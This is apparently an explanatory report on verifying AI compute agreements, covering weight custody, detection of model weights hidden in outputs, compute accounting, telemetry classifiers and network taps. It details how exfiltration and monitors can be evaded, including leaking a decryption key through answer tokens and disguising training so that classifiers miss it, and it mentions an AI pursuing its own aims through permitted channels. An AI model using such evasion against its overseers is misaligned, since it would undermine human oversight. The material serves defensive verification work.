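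Approved software that can decrypt a model could also send the weights elsewhere, which would make the inventory wrong. All sides therefore need to be able to read the software's source code and know that the program on the machine came from that code. To check this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and checks that it gets an identical file.

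Who runs the key service also matters. Using a cloud company's service is easiest, but an attacker who took over the owner's administrator account could rewrite the policy and obtain the key. The owner could instead run a key service on its own machine, but such a service is difficult to build securely. Both arrangements let the owner release the key to itself, which is a problem for a verifier but not for a company protecting its own property.

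The remaining option is to run the key service inside the same TEE as the model, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively including this. This option is awkward on some current systems because the TEE has no permanent storage and would lose the key when it shut down.

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for key-release policies. It is meant for developers who install valuable models on customers' computers. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) quotes OPAQUE executive Imran Siddique as saying it "protects the model from the customer". A verifier needs the model to have the same kind of protection from whoever operates the machines.

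Siddique explains the manifest format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the model's weights and lists the approved software. Both the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, sign it. The machine must renew its permission at set intervals, and if the permission lapses, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. An international agreement could use this feature to stop a model when a site shuts inspectors out, but the approved software would have to enforce the rule.

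There is little public evidence for the format so far. OPAQUE reports that the key exchange worked on an Nvidia H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration runs in a single ordinary program and uses invented attestations and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the program released the key to the approved software but not to a changed version. The 91 accompanying tests check the format's logic, including its records of derived models, but not the cryptographic evidence from the AI chip. OPAQUE also acknowledges the threat from physical attacks on the hardware.

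A manifest identifies a set of weights but doesn't show how they were made. The "bill of materials" prototype by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security is meant to record that.

Scher and Thiergart's speculative idea is to keep one layer of the model in a monitored data centre, so that stolen copies of the rest would be useless on their own. Running the model this way would be slow over long distances, because the central layer is needed to generate every token. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to reach a site 1,000 kilometres away and return, so a 1,000-token answer would take at least 10 seconds longer. A more basic weakness is that the outside operator sees the layer's inputs and outputs on each run, and with enough of these examples might train a replacement.

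### Detecting weights in a model's answers

Even a tightly sealed data centre has to send answers to its users, and the attacker in Rinberg and colleagues' paper uses those answers to pass the model's weights to an accomplice outside. Simple filters can catch crude attempts, such as long strings of digits or text to which a language model assigns very low probability, but a capable attacker can get past these filters.

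Rinberg and colleagues recompute a random sample of answers to check for hidden data. An answer that carries hidden data must differ from what the model would have written, but rounding makes answers without hidden data differ slightly too.

To find out how much an attacker could hide within that noise, the researchers define a security game. The attacker receives *n* random bits, which stand for the weights, and produces an answer. A "warden", who knows the seed, then decides whether to flag the answer. If the warden lets it through, the accomplice tries to recover the bits from it, and the attacker wins if every bit is right. A secure warden rarely flags honest answers and keeps the attacker's chance of winning hardly any higher than that of guessing all the bits, which is 2⁻ⁿ.

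The limit on leakage comes from counting the answers that the warden would accept. If it would accept |*A*ₜ| different tokens at position *t*, the whole answer can carry at most

log₂|*A*₁| + log₂|*A*₂| + … + log₂|*A*ₗ| bits

where *l* is the number of tokens. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, and the warden would accept only one token at 490 positions and either of two at the other ten. The answer can then carry at most 10 bits, or 0.02 bits per token, whatever method the attacker uses. This resembles what the researchers found, since rounding left the choice open for about 2 per cent of tokens. They caution that an attacker who also controls the prompts might find some that leave more choices open.

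The warden needs an estimate of how likely an honest server was to produce each token. Rinberg and colleagues offer two estimators, one for each common way of drawing tokens at random:

- **Token-DiFR**, introduced earlier, is for services that use the Gumbel-Max trick. The version here estimates how likely small errors in the scores were to put the logged token on top.
- **Token-IPT-DiFR** is for services that lay the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and take the token at a random point. Suppose "cat" covers 0 to 0.6, "dog" 0.6 to 0.9 and "fox" the rest, and the seed gives 0.59. The correct token is "cat". The estimator replaces the point with a narrow bell curve. If the curve's standard deviation is 0.01, about 16 per cent of it lies over "dog", which could therefore be an honest error, and practically none lies over "fox".

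The experiments used only Token-DiFR, on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights. Each model answered 500 prompts from real conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. On the largest, a Qwen model, about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens received the most suspicious score possible. The researchers therefore added a second check, which tests whether the token was among the model's eight highest-scoring choices before randomness was added. A suspicious token that passes this check can carry at most 3 bits, whereas one from anywhere in a vocabulary of 150,000 could carry about 17.

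With both checks, Rinberg and colleagues put the possible leakage from the Qwen model below 0.5 per cent of what an unmonitored attacker could send. If a service sent out 1 terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The false-positive rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1 per cent), while the introduction gives it as 10⁻² per cent (0.01 per cent), a hundred times lower. A site that checked 10 billion tokens a day would wrongly flag a million of them at the lower rate and 100 million at 1 per cent. Each model wrote at most 250,000 tokens in the experiments, so a rate of 0.01 per cent means at most 25 wrongly flagged tokens per model.

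The limit also applies only to the content of the answers. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody carries a disk out or sends signals through the timing of the replies. They also assume a tamper-evident log of every input, output and seed, checks chosen secretly and at random, and an honest verification server. A company can try to meet these conditions by isolating the server from the rest of its network. If the company is under suspicion, the checks must run in a cluster that the verifier helps to guard, and the verifier must control the sampling.

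Detection alone doesn't stop a leak, so the site could hold each answer until it passes the check and generate it again if it fails. It could also limit the traffic of users and chips that produce many suspicious tokens. Checking only a sample of answers takes less computation, but some of the hidden data will have left the site before anyone responds.

### Watching for slow leaks

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and leave each site to decide when the scores justify an alarm, which is hard to get right on a busy service. In a paper from October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried raising an alarm at the first token that fails both checks. This rule raised a false alarm on at least 98 per cent of streams of 250 honest answers and missed every attack by an attacker who didn't know the seed.

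Their own monitor keeps the running total of evidence described in the section on recomputation, so a site can check after every answer without accumulating false alarms. They tested it on four models, using 1,000 streams per model, assembled by resampling recorded answers. It raised no false alarms on the honest streams. When the attacker didn't know the seed, it caught every attack stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

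An attacker who knows the seed can stay much closer to honest behaviour, and detection then depends on the model as well as the rate of leakage:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 0.018 | 46 per cent |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 0.036 | All |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | 0.010 | 6 per cent |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | 0.026 | All |
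| Qwen, 30 billion weights, mixture of experts | 0.030 | None |

The last model makes larger errors in honest reruns, so the monitor has to tolerate more mismatch before it counts any as evidence. Checking more answers would help only where the leak pushes mismatches above the tolerated rate, because below that rate the evidence doesn't accumulate.

Reducing the noise in honest runs would leave less room for hidden data. If the verifier could reproduce every run exactly, it would accept only one token at each position, so an answer that passed the check could carry no hidden data in its choice of tokens (log₂ 1 = 0). The exact methods described earlier are therefore useful for preventing theft as well as identifying models. Another defence is to keep the seed from the server. Rinberg and colleagues consider a design where the server receives the random number for each token only after committing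 to the previous token, though this would require constant communication between the machines.

### How long a leak would take

A limit on hidden bits per token gives a limit on the speed of theft:

days = weight size in bits / (tokens per day × hidden bits per token)

A 1-terabyte model has 8 × 10¹² bits. If the service produces 10¹⁰ tokens a day, the times are:

| Hidden bits per token | Days | Years |
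|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 2.2 |
| 0.03 | About 27,000 | 73 |
| 0.01 | 80,000 | 219 |

The number of tokens has to include those from every site that serves the model, because an attacker who controlled several sites could take a different part of the weights from each. This number also greatly affects how long the theft would take. The traffic of 1 terabyte a day in Rinberg and colleagues' example would be about 250 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in the table. At 0.03 bits per token, the theft would take about three years instead of 73.

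A thief can also save time by copying less than the full file. Compressing the weights from 8 bits to 4 halves the copying time. Someone who already has the base model needs only the changes to it. If these are stored as an adapter with 1 per cent as many weights, copying takes eight days instead of 800, or 800 days instead of 80,000.

Rinberg and colleagues point out that if stealing a model takes months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the end. This is reasonably reassuring for a company worried about competitors, but less so for a government, because a model that was dangerous when the theft began may still be dangerous three years later.

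Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that slow leaks are a more immediate threat to small secrets. One such secret is the key that decrypts the model's weights, often only 256 bits long. At 0.03 bits per token, the key could leak in about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. A thief who had already copied the encrypted file from ordinary storage could then decrypt the whole model. A site that relies on leaks being slow therefore has to guard the encrypted file too, and keep the key away from the program that writes the answers.

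## Showing that no undeclared work runs on the same chips

Keeping a model's weights inside known data centres doesn't show what the chips there are doing. Data centre B may have permission to run N, the fine-tuned model from the earlier ledger, and every answer an inspector samples may match. The operator could still use the same chips at night to fine-tune N again, train a new model or run one that isn't in the registry, and none of this work would appear in the log.

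A verifier can limit undeclared work by accounting for nearly all of the chips' time, or by watching and restricting the data that moves between the chips and the outside world.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Compute accounting compares the work that a set of chips could have done with the work that the prover declared and the verifier confirmed. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 720-hour month. If confirmed work accounts for 705,600 of them, the other 14,400, or 2 per cent, are unexplained.

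Counting the chip-hours is easier than the other steps. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on each server's power supply and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

It is much harder to say how many chip-hours the declared work needed. The share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work can be anything from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. The verifier can't simply accept the prover's figure, because a prover could claim that a job took longer than it did and use the difference for something else. One solution is to assume that every declared job ran about as fast as anyone could have run it:

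chip-hours explained = declared operations / (3,600 × best realistic operations per second)

Suppose the verifier thinks that no one can run an H100 at more than 40 per cent of its top speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. To explain 705,600 chip-hours, the prover then has to show about 10²⁴ operations of declared work.

If the prover's engineers have secretly reached 44 per cent, the same work took only about 641,000 chip-hours. That left the prover nearly 79,000 chip-hours to spare, though the account shows only 14,400 as unexplained. If an honest prover's chips average 36 per cent, a full month of declared work explains only 648,000 chip-hours, and the unexplained tenth of the month looks suspicious.

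Baker and colleagues would narrow this range by studying the speeds that developers achieve on similar work. The verifier could also help an honest prover speed up its software, though rivals may not want to give each other better technology. An unexplained share of 2 per cent is therefore optimistic and is used here only as an example.

### Power meters and other sensors

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to draw up the account, which a verifier can partly combine:

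| Method | Estimate of all the work done | Work that counts as explained | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours the declared work needs at the best realistic speed | The prover may have found a faster way |
| Infer operations from power | Power use × energy efficiency | Declared operations, with an allowance for repeated ones | Efficiency varies with the task and the conditions |
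| Match physical patterns | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose power or data pattern fits the declared work | The prover may imitate the pattern in less time |

The second method multiplies the power a chip draws by the number of operations it gets out of each unit of energy, and adds this up over time:

operations = ∫ *P*(*t*)·*e*(*t*) d*t*

where *P* is the power in watts and *e* is the number of operations per joule. The power is simple to measure, but *e* depends on the kind of arithmetic, the traffic to and from memory, the clock speed and even the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, its throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. An error of that size would swallow most of the 2 per cent in the example.

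The method must allow for repeated operations because training software often recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them. This recalculation is legitimate, but a prover could overstate how much of it takes place. Banning all repetition would remove that uncertainty but make training considerably less efficient. The method suits inference better, since inference normally has no such repetition.

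More detailed measurements reduce the error but cost more. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling and networking equipment. To measure each chip precisely, the operator might have to redesign its servers to fit thousands of small sensors between the chips and their power supplies.

The third method is to examine how power use or data traffic changes over time. The verifier can run the declared job on similar chips in a trusted cluster and compare its pattern with the data centre's. But Scher and Thiergart point out that a state could make training look like inference if it accepted 20 per cent slower training.

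Sensors also can't show that the declared work is genuine, so the verifier still has to recompute a sample of it. Baker and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind are best when a small share of undeclared work would do little harm. They expect this to be more often the case early in an agreement, because the computing needed for a given capability falls over time.

### Telling training from inference

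AI chips already report readings about themselves, called telemetry, which data-centre staff use to monitor equipment. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether these readings can reveal training that an operator is trying to hide.

The nine readings, taken once a second, cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data the chip sends and receives over its link to its host computer. They reveal nothing directly about the weights, the data or the code, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the chip.

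The method has some basis in physics. Training runs a forward pass, as inference does, and then a backward pass, which calculates the gradients and takes about twice as much computation. Training therefore needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An operator can spread this energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that they had disguised, and 352 were inference runs. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They then built a classifier that labels a 30-second stretch of readings as training or not.

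It was right 98.2 per cent of the time, but it wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the stretches that were not training. If the 1,000-chip data centre ran only honest inference, about 22,000 chip-hours a month would be wrongly flagged at that rate, more than the 14,400 that the account left unexplained. A regulator could demand stronger evidence before flagging anything, but it would then miss more training. The true rate is also uncertain, since the paper reports perfect accuracy on undisguised work in a separate test.

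To test the classifier against deliberate disguise, Rahman and Tajdari played both sides over five rounds. They invented new disguises, retrained the classifier on them and tried again. For each type of disguise, they also tested a version of the classifier that had never seen it:

| Type of hidden training | Detected when the disguise was new to the classifier |
|---|---|
| Disguises designed without access to the classifier | 95 per cent on average |
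| Training spread over several chips | 99.6 per cent or more |
| Full fine-tuning, by an evader who had studied the classifier | 87 per cent |
| Fine-tuning with adapters, by an evader who had studied the classifier | 43 per cent |

Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case. This favours the verifier in the long run, provided it learns of new disguises. But the weakest result was for adapters, which are among the cheapest ways to alter a model.

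The experiments used at most eight chips in one machine, and the disguises relied on standard AI software. A developer who writes its own low-level code might hide training better. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the operator can't falsify the readings. An owner who controls the machine's software could falsify them unless the chip protected and signed them, and that protection would have the same security problems as attestation.

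Undeclared work would be harder to hide from an outside power meter. On one desktop computer, the researchers compared the chip's own power reading with the power drawn at the wall. The rest of the machine used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during several of the disguises, because those disguises kept the main processor busy.

An unregistered model that was only answering questions would also escape the classifier, because it would look like any other inference.

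### Limiting the links between groups of chips

A verifier can also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them, for example by dividing the chips into the 128-chip groups described earlier, each with only a slow link to the outside. Scher and Thiergart calculate how slow that link would have to be.

When developers train a model across many groups, each group usually has a copy of the model, trains it on its own share of the text, and exchanges gradients with the other groups after every step. Scher and Thiergart base their figures on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights:

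- **Training:** The gradients for one step take up about 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. A step lasts about 6.2 seconds, so each group has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second.
- **Inference:** A group can read about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, this is 85 kilobytes per second.

The difference is a factor of about 1.5 million. A prover who wanted to cheat would use methods designed for slow connections, so Scher and Thiergart assume that the groups exchange their results 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100. Training would then need about 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which is enough for text but would make even this low-bandwidth training about 100 times slower.

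The prover could also train one very large model by giving each group different layers. The groups would then exchange the intermediate results for each token instead of the gradients. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the limit would hold such a run to 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the prover could compress the data by a factor of 100, compared with about 2.6 million per second in Llama's training.

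Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code. They would also have to rule out hidden connections, perhaps by putting each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that such a system could be ready in less than two years.

The limit would also hinder honest users. Images and video may not fit through the slow link, and loading the Llama model would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that occasionally opens a fast connection, for example once every 48 hours. The groups could also use this connection to exchange training results, but at 6.2 seconds per step, each would train for about 28,000 steps between exchanges. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500 steps between exchanges, on much smaller models.

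The slow link does not prevent training inside one group. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 128 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²³ operations in a month. Training takes roughly 6 operations per weight for each token, so the group could fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights on more than 300 billion tokens in that time. The same group could then use the new model to answer requests, and the slow link could easily carry the answers.

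The limit would also barely slow the inference that generates training data, and Scher and Thiergart warn that this inference could become most of the cost of training.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues would use taps to check whether the traffic inside a cluster fits the declared work. But manufacturers would have to redesign some of the most advanced networking hardware before taps could capture all communication between chips. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but capture less of the traffic. The traffic must also be unencrypted, or the prover has to share the key with the device that analyses the traffic.

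Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a simpler arrangement for rival states. The taps would go on the cables that carry requests and answers into and out of a group of perhaps a few hundred chips. Hidden work is of little use unless its results get out, so the aim is to be able to explain everything that leaves the group. For one request, the process would go like this:

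1. The request arrives and the model answers it. The tap copies all the traffic in both directions and hashes it in pieces. It has fixed circuits and no software, which leaves an attacker little to exploit.
2. The tap sends the hashes, and nothing else, towards the verifier. An optical splitter gives the prover the same signal, so the prover can recalculate the hashes and confirm that they contain no stolen data. The prover's equipment then retransmits them at altered times, in case the tap had hidden a message in the timing. The verifier's tap receives a copy of the retransmission and can check that the prover has changed nothing.
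3. The prover stores the traffic, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated auditing room inside the data centre. The prover has to supply the matching data.
5. At least three separately built computer systems examine the data. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the third. Each checks the data against the hashes, reruns the job and looks for prohibited models or uses.
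6. A result leaves the room only if the systems agree. If the job was compliant, the result can be as short as the list of hashes that they checked.

The prover therefore holds all the readable records and the verifier holds only hashes. Confidential data never leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each can check their output using its own chips. Both sides have to inspect only simple optical parts, such as splitters made of fused glass.

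A prover that can't supply data matching a hash fails the check. If a rerun gives a different answer or the three systems' results don't match, the two sides have to investigate. The taps also provide an independent record of outgoing answers, which recomputation lacks, so a prover could no longer log a different answer from the one it sent.

Cankaya would add an optional test of what is in a machine's memory. The verifier fills the memory with random data, then asks for random pieces of it and times the replies. A machine still holding an undeclared model would not have room for all the data. It could fetch the missing pieces from another machine, but that takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds, compared with about 100 from its own memory. Filling the fast memory of a whole group would interrupt its work for tens of minutes. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a verifier can use the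 timing to distinguish one server's memory from another's over a data-centre network.

The taps miss any data that leaves another way, such as by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could realistically hold these hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. At 1 kilobit per second, smuggling out a 1.4-gigabyte adapter for a 70-billion-weight model would take about 130 days. But the same channel could carry 5 million tokens of text a day, at 17 bits per token, so this limit would be much better at stopping weights from being smuggled out than at stopping a small secret inference service.

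Nobody has yet built the design, or a tap with all the properties it requires. Cankaya wants it to use parts already on the market, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. It is still unclear how much of a real data centre's outgoing traffic a verifier could explain, because the cables carry file transfers, administrators' sessions and the messages that coordinate the servers, as well as answers.

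### What readers objected to

Cankaya published the draft online to invite criticism. One reader argued that exact reruns would require all software in the data centre to behave identically each time, and that any update could break this. The reader added that this would burden honest work too, and push both honest and dishonest work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that inference software usually does give identical results under fixed conditions, as the tests of bit-exact verification had found. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready, which would leave secret fine-tuning less protected.

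Two readers worried about false alarms. The auditing room would use AI programs to judge whether an answer served a prohibited purpose, and these programs will sometimes be wrong. A prover could cheat just rarely enough that the alarms stayed within the normal error rate, until the verifier learned to ignore them. This is the most damaging objection, because the design relies on the prover fearing serious consequences if it is caught even once. The draft calls for an agreed procedure to tell faults from cheating but does not supply one.

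Another reader pointed out that the design assumes a human adversary who fears the consequences. An AI model that pursued its own aims through permitted channels might not be deterred. Its traffic would pass every check on whether it came from the declared model, so catching it would depend on the programs that judge the content.

Readers also asked about training across several data centres. Cankaya would treat each data centre as a separate island and sample the traffic between them at random. Data centres that the verifier doesn't know exist, which readers also asked about, are outside the scope of the design.

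### What fits into the unexplained hours

Suppose that these methods together leave the 1,000-chip data centre with the original 14,400 unexplained chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that is

14,400 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

The EU's threshold for models with systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, nearly 500 times as many. A prover who used only the unexplained hours would need about 40 years to reach it, so the account is good evidence that nobody is secretly training a frontier model on these chips.

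The margin shrinks as data centres grow. With 100,000 chips, an unexplained 2 per cent comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations a month, and the prover could reach the EU threshold in five months. A verifier would have to demand a much smaller unexplained share from the largest sites, where the equipment is also the most complicated to measure.

Even in the small data centre, the unexplained hours are far more than the prover needs to alter a model. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights takes about 6 × 70 billion = 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the unexplained hours are enough for about 49 billion tokens. Many changes need much less computation. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 18 minutes on one chip, so the prover could do this some 49,000 times in the unexplained hours. The account would have to be accurate to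 about one part in 2.5 million to reveal a single such run, but the time of day alone can shift a cluster's output by 1 per cent.

Compute accounting is therefore much better at limiting the creation of large models than their alteration. A verifier is more likely to catch an altered model once someone uses it, because its answers have to pass through a tapped cable and an exact rerun of the registered model would not reproduce them all.

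## Models that exist outside the controlled system

Tapping a cable can reveal an altered model only at a site inspectors know about. Many models run elsewhere, and anyone who wants to break a rule has good reason to use one. A model can be outside the controlled system because its developer published the weights, someone stole them, another developer trained it to imitate a controlled model's outputs, or someone trained it in secret.

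### Published weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can count the copies. A registry can still list the model, and inspectors can easily recognise it on monitored chips because they can download it themselves. But the owner of an unmonitored computer can run or fine-tune the model without telling anyone.

How much this matters depends on how good the published models are. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at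 three months and 7 points, so open models do not seem to be catching up. The lag also varies with the task, and was about seven months on a test of furniture assembly listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

A lag of a few months can still be a large difference in ability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on a different index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

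Running a leading open model takes fairly modest equipment. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte. Sixteen H100 chips together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and some working space. They would cost about $800,000 as a cluster, at the prices used in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). If the weights take up 8 bits each, compressing them to 4 would let the model fit on a single server with eight H100s. Such a server has a power capacity of 10.2 kilowatts, according to the data-centre industry report *Compute at Scale* (2023), about as much as three or four electric kettles.

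Even strict proposals would not cover such machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employs Barnett and Rahman, has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. The agreement would require owners to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, so a cluster of exactly 16 would be exempt.

### Open models that resist fine-tuning

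Developers could limit the harm from published models by making them difficult to alter, though they initially had little ability to do so. In 2024, Volkov's *Badllama 3* described how to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 in minutes. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest readiness rating to models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes.

The following month, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported a more encouraging result. The researchers removed texts about biological threats from the pre-training data, which left little dangerous knowledge for an attacker to bring back. The 6.9-billion-weight models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. But at the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed earlier, a single H100 could do that much fine-tuning in about nine hours, and an attacker with a small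 cluster could do far more. The models could also still use dangerous information in the prompt.

This approach makes some harmful alterations harder to make. It does not show where the copies are, and it does not help if the dangerous ability is one the developer wanted the model to have, such as skill at AI research.

### Stolen weights

Fewer people have a stolen model than a published one, and the thief has to keep it away from monitored chips, where its weights would match the registry. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further if only a small group has them. Verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

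The theft may also have happened during training, before any containment began. While training a frontier model, developers typically spread many copies of its weights over different chips and save many checkpoints. Barnett says that verifiably deleting weights is an unsolved problem.

### Distilled models

Guarding a teacher model's weights does not prevent distillation, because a developer needs only the teacher's answers to train a student model. Suppose a developer buys a billion tokens of answers for $10,000, at $10 per million, and uses them to fine-tune an open model with 70 billion weights. The training takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 18 hours on 16 H100s, a cluster too small to require registration.

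This calculation shows that distillation is cheap, but it doesn't measure how well distillation works. A billion tokens of answers might teach the student to solve certain kinds of problem without making it as capable as the teacher. Still, the developer can start from a published model only a few months behind the frontier, so the student may not need to learn much.

The teacher's operator is in the best position to notice distillation. It can see from its logs which customers request unusually large numbers of answers, and can limit or question them. To avoid detection, a developer could spread its requests over many accounts or collect answers that other people have posted online. If the student later trains or runs on monitored chips, the registry will at least gain an entry for it, though the entry may not name the teacher.

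### Training scattered across small sites

A developer who wants to train a large model in secret could divide the work among many sites, each too small to have to register. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, list this "compute structuring" among the risks of new training methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit.

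A family of methods called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes this possible. They work like the low-bandwidth training between groups of chips described earlier. In Rahman's examples, each site often trains its own copy of the model for about 19 steps, then compresses the changes to its weights by a factor of about 150 before the sites exchange and average them.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how far a developer could get in two years with ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second and sites no more powerful than 16 H100s. Scattered training wastes computation because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Small sites also have limited memory, which pushes the developer towards a model that is too small for the amount of text it trains on. The simulator therefore multiplies the computation by two factors below 1:

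*C*(quality) = *C* × *η* × *χ*

Here *C* is the number of operations the chips perform, *η* is the share left after losses from scattering, and *χ* is the penalty for a badly proportioned model. The result is the size of an efficient run in one data centre that would produce an equally good model. The legal thresholds apply to *C* × *η*, the computation before the penalty *χ*.

| Threshold to evade | Sites | Hardware cost | Equally good run in one data centre |
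|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's draft agreement) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ (California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column casts doubt on Rahman's conclusion that scattered training could produce models as capable as current frontier models. For $3.8 billion, the developer gets the equivalent of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about what GPT-4 took in 2023 and a third of the estimate for GPT-5. Training methods have improved since GPT-4, so the new model would be better than GPT-4. Rahman also considers the second penalty too harsh for models trained on somewhat more text than is efficient, but this model would be trained on 51 times the efficient amount.

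The estimates for many sites are also much less certain than those for a few. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and the simulator's main efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman assumes the developer can find tens of trillions of tokens of good text and keep the operation secret for up to two years. The cost estimates cover only hardware.

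Internet providers would have little chance of noticing. The sites encrypt their traffic and can keep it below 40 megabits per second, less than an average American connection can upload. Rahman rates the other countermeasures as follows:

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
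| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

The memory limit closes a gap in MIRI's draft agreement, which originally measured clusters only by computing power. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but more than three times the memory, so they could train a larger model without registration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a limit of 1,280 gigabytes and said the limit would nearly double an evader's costs. Rahman's later paper puts the increase at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ operations, with the evader needing about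 five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

The limit would not affect the cheapest evasion in the table, which uses two sites with 16 H100s each, because each site has exactly the permitted amount of memory. Whistleblowers would also be less help, because a handful of people could run two sites, while an operation with thousands of sites needs a large staff, any of whom might report it. For small violations, governments would have to rely mainly on tracking the chips.

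*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's more general objection that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the infrastructure. That would be true if ordinary computers could do the work, but Rahman's developer still needs to buy specialised chips from a supplier, 32 for the smallest run and about 75,000 for the largest.

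For now, few developers have a reason to scatter their chips. Rahman estimates that training across scattered chips costs about three times as much as training in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that multi-gigawatt data centres are easy to track. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, but a company that does this for convenience has no need to hide them.

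Altering an existing model doesn't require scattered training at all, because a single unregistered site with 16 H100s has ample computing power for fine-tuning.

### Hidden data centres

A developer could also put all the chips in one hidden building. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, 5,000 H100s need about 6.4 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, Existential Risk Observatory, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find AI data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 5,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 58 days.

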